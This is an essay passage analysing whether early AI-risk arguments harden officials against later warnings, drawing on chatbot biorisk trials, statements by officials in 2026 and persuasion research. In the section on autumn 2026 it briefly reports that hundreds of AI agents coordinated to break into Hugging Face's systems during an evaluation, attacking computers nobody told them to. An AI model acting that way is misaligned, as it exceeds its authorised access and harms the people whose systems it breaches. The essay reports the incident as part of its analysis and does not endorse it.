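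The GPT-2 rebuttal has lasted seven years, far longer than any effect measured in the inoculation experiments. It has lasted among people who write about AI for a living and regularly have reason to repeat it, which is consistent with research on memory and rehearsal.

### Chatbots and biological weapons

In June 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate pathogens and outlined how to obtain them. The next month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee there was a substantial risk that AI would fill in the missing steps within two or three years, enabling many more people to carry out large biological attacks. Critics, including the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, objected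 that the evidence lacked a comparison with the internet alone, and that if the students could have found the same material with a search engine, the chatbots had added only convenience.

The objection was correct, and in January 2024 the research organisation RAND and OpenAI each published a study that addressed it by including a group with internet access only. RAND's teams planned attacks on paper, and those with chatbots did not produce reliably better plans than those with only the internet. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of ten higher for accuracy than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, but either difference could have been due to chance.

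Those studies tested only planning. In February 2026, the research group Active Site published a randomised trial of laboratory work, in which 153 novices attempted tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had chatbots from the leading developers. About four people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) completed the main set of tasks, compared with about five without them (6.6 per cent). The chatbot group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

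The result supports the critics' original objection to the 2023 claim that chatbots already helped amateurs a great deal, but it doesn't show that chatbots give no help. If chatbots really doubled the share of people who finished, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would miss the difference about seven times in ten.

The trial also used models from mid-2025. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for its newer Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could substantially help attackers who already had ample resources. Anthropic nonetheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A company's assessment of its own product is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the two findings concern different attackers and models, so neither refutes the other.

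David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, applied the older rebuttal to a different subject. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account that admires him, Sacks was discussing a forecast of heavy losses of office jobs on a podcast in May 2025. He cited Anthropic's warnings about biological weapons as an earlier example of the company presenting a legitimate concern in its most sensational form. Whether AI helps people make pathogens has nothing to do with whether it will replace office workers, so Sacks was carrying over a judgement about the speaker. Scott Alexander's 2014 essay had described the same kind of carry-over.

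In the same conversation, Sacks granted that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but objected that nobody had evidence for the level of alarm. The trial could not have influenced him, because the laboratory work began the following month. He was relying on either the criticism of 2023 or his low opinion of the company. That May, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help with such weapons.

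### Forecasts with dates

Sacks made his best-known statement of this kind on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a leap. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote in a post that Marginal Revolution reprinted under the title *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He said those narratives had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the leading models scored about the same on tests, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising.

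Sacks was right that no company had already pulled far ahead of the others, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his caveat that the race was dynamic "so this could change". But few people had forecast a take-off by August 2025. The most prominent dated scenario, *AI 2027*, which Scott Alexander helped write, had come out that April. It placed the decisive events in 2027, so Sacks was calling the forecast wrong before its date.

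He also treated all warnings as depending on a rapid take-off, but a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers is dangerous even if five companies sell something similar. Within two days, Fortune (2025) had reported the post as a set of reasons to think AI's effect on the economy would be fine too, which extended an answer to a theory of runaway intelligence to the dispute over jobs.

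Nine months later, Sacks again pointed to the similarity of the leading models. When the AI Security Institute announced the results for GPT-5.5, he wrote that Mythos was "not a doomsday device" and that every leading model, including the Chinese ones, would match it within about six months. In 2025 he had used this similarity to argue that no single company would dominate, but the danger at issue in 2026 was that attackers would get these tools, and the spread of the capability makes that danger worse. Sacks also argued that the same tools help defenders find and patch existing flaws, and he urged that defenders get them first.

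Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, wrote that August that events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent AGI. "Imminent" can mean within a year or within a decade, and GPT-5 could be evidence against only the one-year forecast. Officials who treat a short forecast as the whole case can plan as if the longer one had failed too.

Some forecasts with specific dates failed. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. By September it plainly was not doing so across the industry, as critics correctly said. The forecast was wrong about the pace, but less so about the direction. By December 2026, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported as a matter of course that leading models were writing their own companies' code. The missed deadline is a reason to discount the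 next date Amodei gives, but not other people's arguments.

### Who supplies the answers

People don't need to remember a rebuttal if an organisation keeps repeating it. In *Import AI 431* (October 2025), Jack Clark wrote that some people were "spending tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI was nothing to fear. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he had an interest in making this claim. He had also handled OpenAI's communications about GPT-2. Sacks replied that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules its smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

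Investors and AI executives started the political fund Leading the Future in August 2025, with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

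Groups like Leading the Future can influence politicians without changing anybody's mind about AI risk. Some of its advertisements against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, attacked him over his former employer's work for the immigration authorities. An advertisement like that can remove a supporter of regulation from politics without making any argument about AI, and other politicians will notice. If they then oppose regulation and cite a weak argument from 2023, that argument may not have influenced their position.

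Advocates who stay silent for fear of inoculating the public against their case remove only a few targets, because somebody is always making a weak argument that professional opponents can answer. Advocates can, however, avoid having their most prominent speakers make the most quotable weak claims, since opponents prefer to quote people with standing. A chief executive's prediction with a specific date is more useful to opponents than an anonymous post.

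### How officials handle evidence

The inoculation experiments mostly used students and members of the public. Political scientists and economists have run experiments with officials, with mixed results. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians figures on how satisfied users were with different suppliers of a public service. When the figures described a public and a private supplier, politicians often misread them in favour of the kind they already preferred. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, politicians relied more on their prior attitudes when they received more evidence.

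Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan, in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, tested a common remedy for motivated reasoning, which is to make people justify their conclusions. Politicians who had to justify their evaluation relied more on their political attitudes and less on the information, which made mistakes more likely. They also resisted the remedy more than ordinary citizens did. Politicians spend their careers defending positions, so an instruction to justify one may simply prompt them to defend it. Requiring officials to answer a technical report on AI in writing may therefore stop them from ignoring it without making them read it more fairly.

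In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville asked policymakers who deal with development aid to estimate a programme's effect, showed them results and asked again. The policymakers changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad news, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. A minister who has built an industrial strategy on AI would receive a warning about AI as bad news, while somebody with no programme to protect might not.

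The most encouraging result comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. More than a year later, those mayors' towns were 10 percentage points more likely to be sending such letters. In a separate experiment, municipal officials were willing to give up something of value to learn research results, changed their beliefs when they saw them, and valued larger studies more. Reminder letters are cheap, bring in money, and face no party opposition, whereas the Danish experiment concerned public and private services, which divide left from right. How officials treat evidence about AI may therefore depend on whether AI has become a partisan issue by the time they see it.

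The officials in these experiments resisted unwelcome evidence without first being given a weak argument, so an official who dismisses a strong case about AI may not have heard a weak one before.

Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, wrote in 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians since late 2024 and that very few of them were well informed about AI or its risks. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed the group's campaign. ControlAI wants to show that briefings work, lawmakers tend to be polite to visitors, and those who had decided that the subject was silly probably declined to meet. Even so, her account suggests that two years after the alarm of 2023, many legislators had no settled answer to the case for AI risk, because they barely knew it.

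### The autumn of 2026

Events in 2026 gave officials much stronger reasons for concern than they had in 2023. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own) coordinated to break into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, warned publicly that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and other industry leaders then called for slower development. If dismissive officials had kept an old rebuttal, they would have had reason to use it in response to these events.

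Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes dozens of lawmakers in both parties announcing proposals within days of Coxon's warning. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the Senate hearings of 2023, demanded answers from Altman about the July break-in. They had heard the early arguments at greater length than almost any of their colleagues and had found them persuasive, so their response doesn't test whether inoculation occurred. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, said that this was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". That fits García Martínez's impression that legislators had been ignorant rather than resistant.

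Ted Cruz is a better test. He chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had supported a federal ban on state AI rules, and was still arguing for free markets in AI in June 2026 (Bolt, 2026, *Ted Cruz*). In September he called the warnings "scary as hell" and said the country needed "substantially more regulation" (The American Conservative, *Potential Vance Challengers Adopt AI Criticism Ahead Of ’28*). By then, more than a dozen Republicans had told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously (Raw Story, 2026, *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk*). Some of them had probably never dismissed the risks.

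Other officials kept their position or became more sceptical. In mid-September, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* records his posts and Speaker Mike Johnson's defence of them. On 16 September, Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill by his fellow Republican John Kennedy that would have required AI companies to keep a switch to shut down a rogue system. RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026), which sides with the bill's opponents, gives the reasons of Paul and the majority leader, John Thune. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) has interviews with doubtful senators in the Capitol. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* is an interview with Sacks, who had by then left his White House post but still co-chaired a presidential advisory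 council.

The table sets out the reasons that these men gave in public and whether they mentioned any earlier warning.

| Official | Response in September 2026 | Reason given | Earlier warning mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Called the danger a hoax | It is like other hoaxes that America has endured | Political scandals and climate change |
| J. D. Vance | Likened the warnings to a Trojan horse | They could lead to harmful regulation | None |
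| Mike Johnson | Defended the word "hoax" | People are not all going to be dead in ten years | Past scares in general |
| David Sacks | Called the alarm a panic | Companies must make their own products safe, and China would not stop | None |
| John Thune | Saw no urgency | Democrats are politicising the issue and holding up an existing bill | None |
| Rand Paul | Blocked Kennedy's bill | Congress should not regulate a whole industry in a day | None |
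| Rick Scott | Doubted the companies | Firms that ask for rules want no competition | Firms that lobbied him when he was governor |
| Ted Budd | Doubted the companies | They may be creating demand for their own security products | None |
| Ted Cruz | Called for more regulation | The warnings were frightening | None |

None of the officials in the table cited GPT-2, chatbots and pathogens, or a missed date for AGI. An old rebuttal might still have shaped what some of them thought, because reporters chose these quotations and a senator stopped in a corridor gives the first reason that comes to mind. But a stock rebuttal should come to mind easily, so if the failed AI warnings of 2019 to 2025 had been familiar to most of these officials, at least one would probably have mentioned them.

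Johnson came closest when he told reporters, "We've all seen this movie before," and described how the media and social media get worked up over some catastrophe. This is the false-alarm effect, but the alarms he had in mind were not about AI. He could have given the same answer if every advocate of AI safety had stayed silent since 2019. Trump's comparison with climate change also drew on an alarm that was not about AI, and it resembles the partisan split that *AI scares and changing public beliefs* had warned of. Trump had earlier said that he favoured kill switches.

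Most of the other answers were about motive. Two weeks after calling the warnings scary, Cruz told Raw Story that he had heard "rent-seeking by giant companies" who wanted the government to lock in their dominance. Vance told the companies much the same as Sacks did. *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, describes the vice president telling anybody building a Frankenstein to stop. Sacks had used the charge of regulatory capture since 2025 and repeated it in August 2026, when, according to Fortune (2026), he was quarrelling with Amodei over regulation and compared Amodei's plan to a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences.

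The charge has force against a company's proposal for licences or testing, since large firms often benefit from rules that small ones can't afford, but it is a poor answer to the claim that AI could escape control. Scott and Budd were replying partly to warnings from people who had left the industry, and a researcher who has resigned gains little from rules that protect his old employer. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified beside Amodei in 2023 and compared the race to Russian roulette in December 2026, gains even less. The charge also applies equally to every new warning from a company, whatever the evidence. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Phillips 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). Delay costs a company money, so it is hard to explain as publicity. But Amodei also wanted a legal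 speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a critic could answer that a limit suits whichever company is already ahead.

The rebuttal based on GPT-2 is easier to disprove, because Marcus's pattern predicts that the company will always release the model in the end. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) quotes a late November Axios report that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could ever be released safely. If the companies withhold those models for years, the prediction will have failed.

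### Excuses and causes

An official's stock rebuttal may be an excuse rather than the real reason for a position. Sacks gave a different main reason at each stage. In August 2025 he argued that the models were too similar for a take-off, in May 2026 that the new tools would help defenders, in August that testing would create a queue, and in September that companies should look after their own safety. He may have been answering a different argument each time. But he always concluded that development should go on with little government control, which suggests that his position didn't depend on any of these reasons.

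Financial and political interests explain much of the rest. Sacks is a venture capitalist who has invested in large technology companies. Trump regards AI as a driver of the stock market, according to AP, and as essential to competition with China. Thune was managing a Senate majority a few weeks before an election in which Democrats hoped to use AI as an issue. Each of them would have had enough reason to resist even if no one had ever made a poor argument about AI.

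Interests also explain some of the movement towards concern, so it isn't clear evidence that inoculation failed. The American Conservative suggests that Cruz, who may run for president in 2028, saw a way to distinguish himself from Vance. Most Americans told pollsters in September that AI was developing too fast, and Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator who wants to ban superintelligence, said voters had rewarded candidates who opposed it in the midterm campaign. An official who changes position to follow voters may still privately think the danger is science fiction.

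A more telling case would be an official who had every political reason to support regulation but refused, citing a particular AI warning that had failed. None of the men in the table fits that description. Cruz comes closest to the opposite, since he had long resisted regulation and changed his position within weeks of new events. He changed his position on the danger but remained suspicious of the companies, which shows that a politician can keep a rebuttal about motive and still accept the warning.

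Officials who did not change their position still took some steps. At the end of September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies that provides for internal and external auditors. He described the approach as self-policing. By 4 December, after Democrats had won control of Congress, AP found several bills in circulation, some with Republican sponsors, but no agreement on which ideas should become law. Phil Aroneanu expected the remaining opposition to "break dramatically", but he has an interest in making that prediction because his group, Irreplaceable, campaigns for a halt to frontier development.

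The new Congress will allow a better comparison than the events of 2026 did, because researchers could hold party and money roughly constant. Some members arriving in January 2027 will never have had to answer an argument about AI risk as legislators, while some returning members have publicly dismissed one. Researchers could match newcomers with returning members of the same party, from similar districts and with similar donors, and record how each responds to the same briefing. If rebutting an argument makes officials more resistant to later ones, the briefing should persuade the returning members who issued rebuttals less than it persuades the newcomers. The groups would be small, and members who dismissed the risk may have differed from the start.

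## Weighing the loss against what early arguments gain

Even if early arguments harden some officials, advocates may have been right to make them. Advocates disagree about the fifth premise, that the loss exceeds what early advocacy gains. Some have long advised waiting for a better case, but in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute urged people who fear AI to say so plainly and often, even if they work in policy.

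### What an early argument can gain

The most visible gain is attention, but it tends not to last. The pause letter of 2023 gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and legislators drafted bills to constrain the most powerful models. By March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported that the public had moved on and was using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties. Attention returned that September, after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's warning.

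The gains from early arguments may last longer than the losses. Among the replies to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* is one from a biomedicine graduate who found the site after the 2023 letter about extinction and had read about AI risk almost constantly since. People whom the letter put off don't write such comments, so the replies can't show how many people it lost for each one it won. But a person lost and a person won don't matter equally, because someone who decides that AI risk is silly usually goes back to other things, while a recruit may spend a career on it and produce evidence that strengthens later arguments.

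An argument that doesn't convince people can still help by making its claim familiar. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to judge plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The students rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true each time. But they had no particular reason to doubt those statements, and repetition may not do the same for a claim that people find ridiculous.

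Early advocacy can also put a subject on the political agenda, so that some officials, like Hawley and Blumenthal, are already familiar with it when something happens. Advocates disagree about how much credit they deserve for this interest. One of Soares's critics thought that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI systems had improved. Soares answered that congressional staff were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, and that blunt advocates had caused much of the shift since. Cruz's change of position fits the critic's account better. Both could be right if events persuaded people partly because advocates had already told them what such events would mean.

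Speaking early also gives an advocate a record, which can help or hurt. Suppose a forecaster says in 2023 that AI agents will one day break into computers nobody told them to attack, and a listener thinks he is equally likely to have insight or to be guessing. If a forecaster with insight would be right 60 per cent of the time and one who was guessing 20 per cent, the break-in of 2026 raises the chance that he has insight from 50 to 75 per cent. Someone who first mentions the danger after the break-in doesn't gain this credibility.

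Finally, speaking first helps with people who form opinions as they go or choose their own reading, since in the framing experiments they tended to keep the first view they adopted. Many officials and columnists fit that description, so advocates can gain or lose the most by reaching them early, depending on whether the argument is persuasive.

### Waiting and speaking plainly

The best reason to wait is that advocates can always speak later but can't take back what they have said. Evidence about AI accumulates without advocates' help, so the same official might hear a much better argument in five years. If nobody yet knows what to ask of governments, as Freitas-Groff's correspondents thought in 2017, attention won now can't produce a useful law and may produce a harmful one. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay compared calls to stop AI with Iranian leftists' confident calls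 for the Shah's regime to end. He pointed out that the regime could end in many ways, some of them terrible, so he would not call for a stop to AI without saying what kind of stop he wanted.

Waiting works only if the evidence arrives well before the danger and a late start still leaves enough time to build institutions, which takes years. Freitas-Groff himself thought that early work on coordination between the main developers could be useful later, even if outreach about superintelligence was premature.

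Soares argues that people who hold back make worse arguments. They fear extinction but talk about terrorists using chatbots, because that sounds more respectable. On this view, the cautious argument is itself the weak early case. He describes a dinner in late 2024 where he encouraged the other guests to speak openly to an elected official. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians build nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might start to wipe people out in as little as three years. Soares adds that an advocate who talks only about biological weapons this year may exasperate a legislator by coming back next year to say that everyone is on course to die.

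Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares had wanted it to name the threat of extinction and give regulators real power. He thought a bill asking for little more than annual safety reports made no sense if everyone's life was at risk, and that politicians therefore saw it as regulation of an ordinary industry. J. D. Vance, for example, objected that AI rules would entrench the existing companies. Soares admits that he and his friend each took the same events as support for what they already believed. A critic pointed out that the companies and investors who had lobbied against the bill would hardly have switched sides if it had been stronger.

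His better evidence is how people received his book, which doesn't soften its conclusion. Of about seven national security professionals he and his co-author asked for an endorsement, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and some praised the book only in private. These readers also had a whole book of arguments, so their praise is weak evidence of how people respond to a poor argument. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 noted that bluntness working in 2025 doesn't prove that it would have worked in 2023.

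Both camps think unconvincing arguments do harm, but they disagree about which ones are unconvincing. One commenter warned against arguing that people should worry about even a tiny chance of AI catastrophe because the stakes are huge. People hear such appeals regularly and have learned to ignore them, so they have a stock rebuttal ready before anyone mentions AI. Soares agreed that advocates who retreat to that argument do a lot of damage. Researchers could test the rest of the disagreement by giving one group the respectable version of the case for AI risk and another the blunt version, then showing both groups the same strong case months later.

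### A break-even calculation

The replication by Fransen and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the loss. The strong attack lowered belief by 2.22 points among untreated students and by 1.40 among inoculated students. If that belief stands for a dismissive view of AI risk, and the attack for a strong later case, somebody who has kept a rebuttal moves 0.82 points less than somebody who hasn't. Resistance also fades. Banas and Rains found an advantage of 0.42 immediately and 0.35 after two weeks or more, and scaling by that ratio reduces the difference to 0.68 points. If 30 per cent of the audience kept a rebuttal, the average loss is 0.30 × 0.68, or about 0.2 points per person the later case reaches.

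Early advocacy can make up for this by helping the later case reach more people, for instance because editors already know the subject. If the later case would have reached 40 per cent of the audience without early advocacy, the average movement across the whole audience would have been 0.40 × 2.22 = 0.89 points. After early advocacy, each person reached moves only about 2.02 points, so the later case must reach 0.89 / 2.02, or about 44 per cent of the audience, to produce the same average movement.

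More generally, if a share *p* of the audience kept a rebuttal, the later case has to reach 1 / (1 − 0.31*p*) times as many people to make up for the loss. The table gives results for different values of *p* and different assumptions about how well the rebuttal lasts.

| Share who kept a rebuttal | How well it lasts | Average loss per person reached | Reach needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
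| 10% | Fades slightly | 0.07 | 41% |
| 30% | Fades slightly | 0.21 | 44% |
| 60% | Fades slightly | 0.41 | 49% |
| Everyone | Fades slightly | 0.68 | 58% |
| 30% | Fades for five years with no reminder | 0.03 | 41% |
| 60% | Doesn't fade, because opponents repeat it | 0.49 | 51% |

The fifth row uses the slower of the two forgetting curves fitted earlier to the climate experiment by Maertens and colleagues. The estimate of 0.82 could plausibly be as low as 0.39 or as high as 1.25, which puts the break-even reach in the 30 per cent case between 42 and 47 per cent. The inputs come from students and from topics unrelated to AI, so the result is only a rough indication of scale.

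The calculation leaves out any direct effect of the early case on concern, which could matter more than resistance. If hearing the rebuttal also lowered concern by half a point among the 30 per cent who kept it, that loss would apply whether or not they heard the later case, and the reach needed would rise to about 52 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the rebuttals that columnists would have supplied anyway. If 20 per cent of the audience would have kept one without any early advocacy, that advocacy is responsible for only the other 10 per cent, and the reach needed falls to about 41 per cent.

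A small, decisive audience can reverse the result. Suppose the later case will go to the chair of the committee that handles AI legislation. Her job guarantees that she will receive the briefing, so early advocacy can't raise her chance of hearing it. An average effect doesn't describe her either, because she has either kept a rebuttal or she hasn't. If she will back a bill only when the briefing moves her by at least 1.8 points, she will back it without a rebuttal, when she moves 2.22 points, but not with one, when she moves 1.54. A 30 per cent chance that she kept a rebuttal is then a 30 per cent chance of losing the bill, and a better-informed public may not make up for that. If she needed only 1.5 points, the rebuttal wouldn't change her decision. Early advocacy is therefore riskiest with officials who will hear the case eventually and whose decision is close.

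Opponents who keep repeating a rebuttal can also make the loss outweigh the gain. In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021), regular testing prolonged the effect of the *Bad News* game, and a further experiment suggested that players had not simply memorised their earlier answers. A column that returns to the same failed forecast every few weeks may prolong a dismissive view in the same way. But professional opponents would repeat something anyway, so early advocacy adds to the loss only if it gives them better material.

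### Arguing early with less resistance

Advocates can also try to reduce the loss itself. The method with the most evidence is the two-sided message, which mentions objections to a claim as well as reasons for it. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, reports from his pooled analyses that two-sided messages that answered the objections persuaded people slightly better than one-sided messages, which ignore objections (42 studies, *r* = 0.08, or roughly *d* = 0.16). Two-sided messages that left the objections unanswered did slightly worse than one-sided messages (65 studies, *r* = −0.05, or about *d* = −0.10). Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, found the same ranking of the three types across 17 different messages.

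The contrast between the first AI Impacts round and the Harvard event fits this order. The pooled averages are small, though, and results vary enough between studies that a one-sided message will sometimes do better. The averages also measure only immediate persuasion, so they don't show whether people resist the next message less. There is some reason to expect that they do, because people who think they have argued well against a message become surer of their own view, and it is harder to think so when the speaker has already answered the obvious objection.

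An advocate with a premature argument has difficulty using this method, because the obvious objection is that the evidence doesn't exist yet, and he can't produce it. He can defend a narrower claim, such as that developers should let outsiders test their systems, or explain why the evidence would be missing at this stage even if the danger were real. If he can't answer an important objection, honesty may still require him to mention it, and by O'Keefe's figures the penalty for doing so is small.

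O'Keefe's other results give some support for speaking plainly. Across 17 studies, messages that stated their conclusion outright were more persuasive than messages that left it unstated, with a correlation of about 0.10, and the advantage was as large among people who had started out opposed. There are exceptions, such as an experiment mentioned in *Variations of standpoint explicitness in advertising* (2010) in which an advertisement that left its conclusion implicit did better. Spelling out the supporting argument gave a slightly larger advantage, about 0.14 across 18 studies. An advocate who has ten minutes with a minister should probably give one argument in full rather than the conclusions of five.

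Soares complains that when an official asks how bad things look, people who are unsure whether the risk is 25 or 90 per cent answer so hesitantly that the official misses what they are sure of, which is that the race to build superintelligence is reckless. But overconfidence also does harm, as the vaccine trial by Batteux and colleagues showed. An advocate can avoid both problems by stating firmly what he is sure of and expressing doubt only about the rest, usually the date, for which he can give a conditional forecast.

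Nobody appears to have tested what happens when a speaker says that an argument is provisional. The closest evidence comes from Tormala and Petty's experiments, in which resisting a message made students harder to persuade only if they thought it contained the strongest arguments available. A speaker who tells an official that this is an early version of the case, and describes the test results that would strengthen it, gives her less reason to think she has beaten the best argument. He also gives her an excuse to ignore the subject until those results appear. That drawback may be acceptable unless she has a decision to make this year.

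Some of the replies to Soares give advice on how to talk about AI risk. One commenter noticed that his examples of courageous statements begin with "I", as in "I don't think humanity should be doing it", while his timid examples tell listeners what they must agree to. Another warned against treating a disputed claim as obvious, because listeners then wonder whether the speaker thinks they are fools. This second commenter tells people that the huge importance of AI is easier to accept than the idea that an AI might want to take their things. Such advice might reduce the sense of threat that McGuire thought inoculation needed, but nobody has measured whether it does.

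### Inoculating audiences against stock rebuttals

Advocates can also use inoculation. If an advocate expects opponents to say that AI companies exaggerate the danger to sell their products, she can raise the charge first. She might tell her audience that they will hear it, that it has some basis because OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 came to nothing, and that it is a good reason not to take a company's word. She would then describe tests by outsiders, or warnings from researchers with nothing to sell. Listeners who later hear the charge from an opponent will already know an answer.

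Most experiments on deliberate inoculation suggest that this should work to some extent. In climate research, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, reported that explaining a misleading argument technique beforehand reduced its influence, but Schmid-Petri and Bürger (2021) could not replicate the result for false experts. The inoculation also needs repeating for the protection to last. Campaigners in other movements are already following this work. Faunalytics, a group that supplies research to animal advocates, summarized the booster experiments in *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*.

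Such a message should go to people who already take the danger seriously. The choice of rebuttal matters too. None of the officials who publicly explained their positions in September 2026 mentioned GPT-2, so an advocate who opens a briefing with that episode may teach a senator a rebuttal he didn't know. Several did say that the companies wanted rules to keep out competitors, so an advocate briefing them would do better to answer that claim. The GPT-2 story is more suitable for a journalist who covers AI.

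One objection to inoculating an audience against reassuring arguments is that it is manipulative, since the method protects false beliefs as well as true ones. If AI turns out to be safer than advocates fear, an audience they have inoculated will be slower to find out. An advocate who wants her audience to reason well should want it to hear the best reassuring arguments in their strongest form and judge them fairly.

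O'Keefe's paper offers part of a reply. He compared the results of persuasion research with standards of fair argument, such as stating a conclusion clearly, giving reasons for it and answering objections. Messages that met the standards were usually slightly more persuasive. A message that answers an objection in advance is to that extent just an honest argument. But O'Keefe doesn't claim that dishonest methods never work, and he points out that people with poor arguments do worse when listeners examine those arguments closely. Advocates with weak early cases are therefore the most tempted to discourage close examination.

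Whether the method is manipulative depends largely on how the advocate treats the opposing argument. If she states it as its best defenders would and answers it, the debate is fair, even though she chose the order. It is manipulative to state a weak version so that people will feel entitled to dismiss the real one, which is the same effect advocates fear bad arguments will have on their own case.

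Researchers could show people who have seen such a message one sound reassurance about AI and one poor one, then check whether the message improved their judgement or only made them suspicious of good news.
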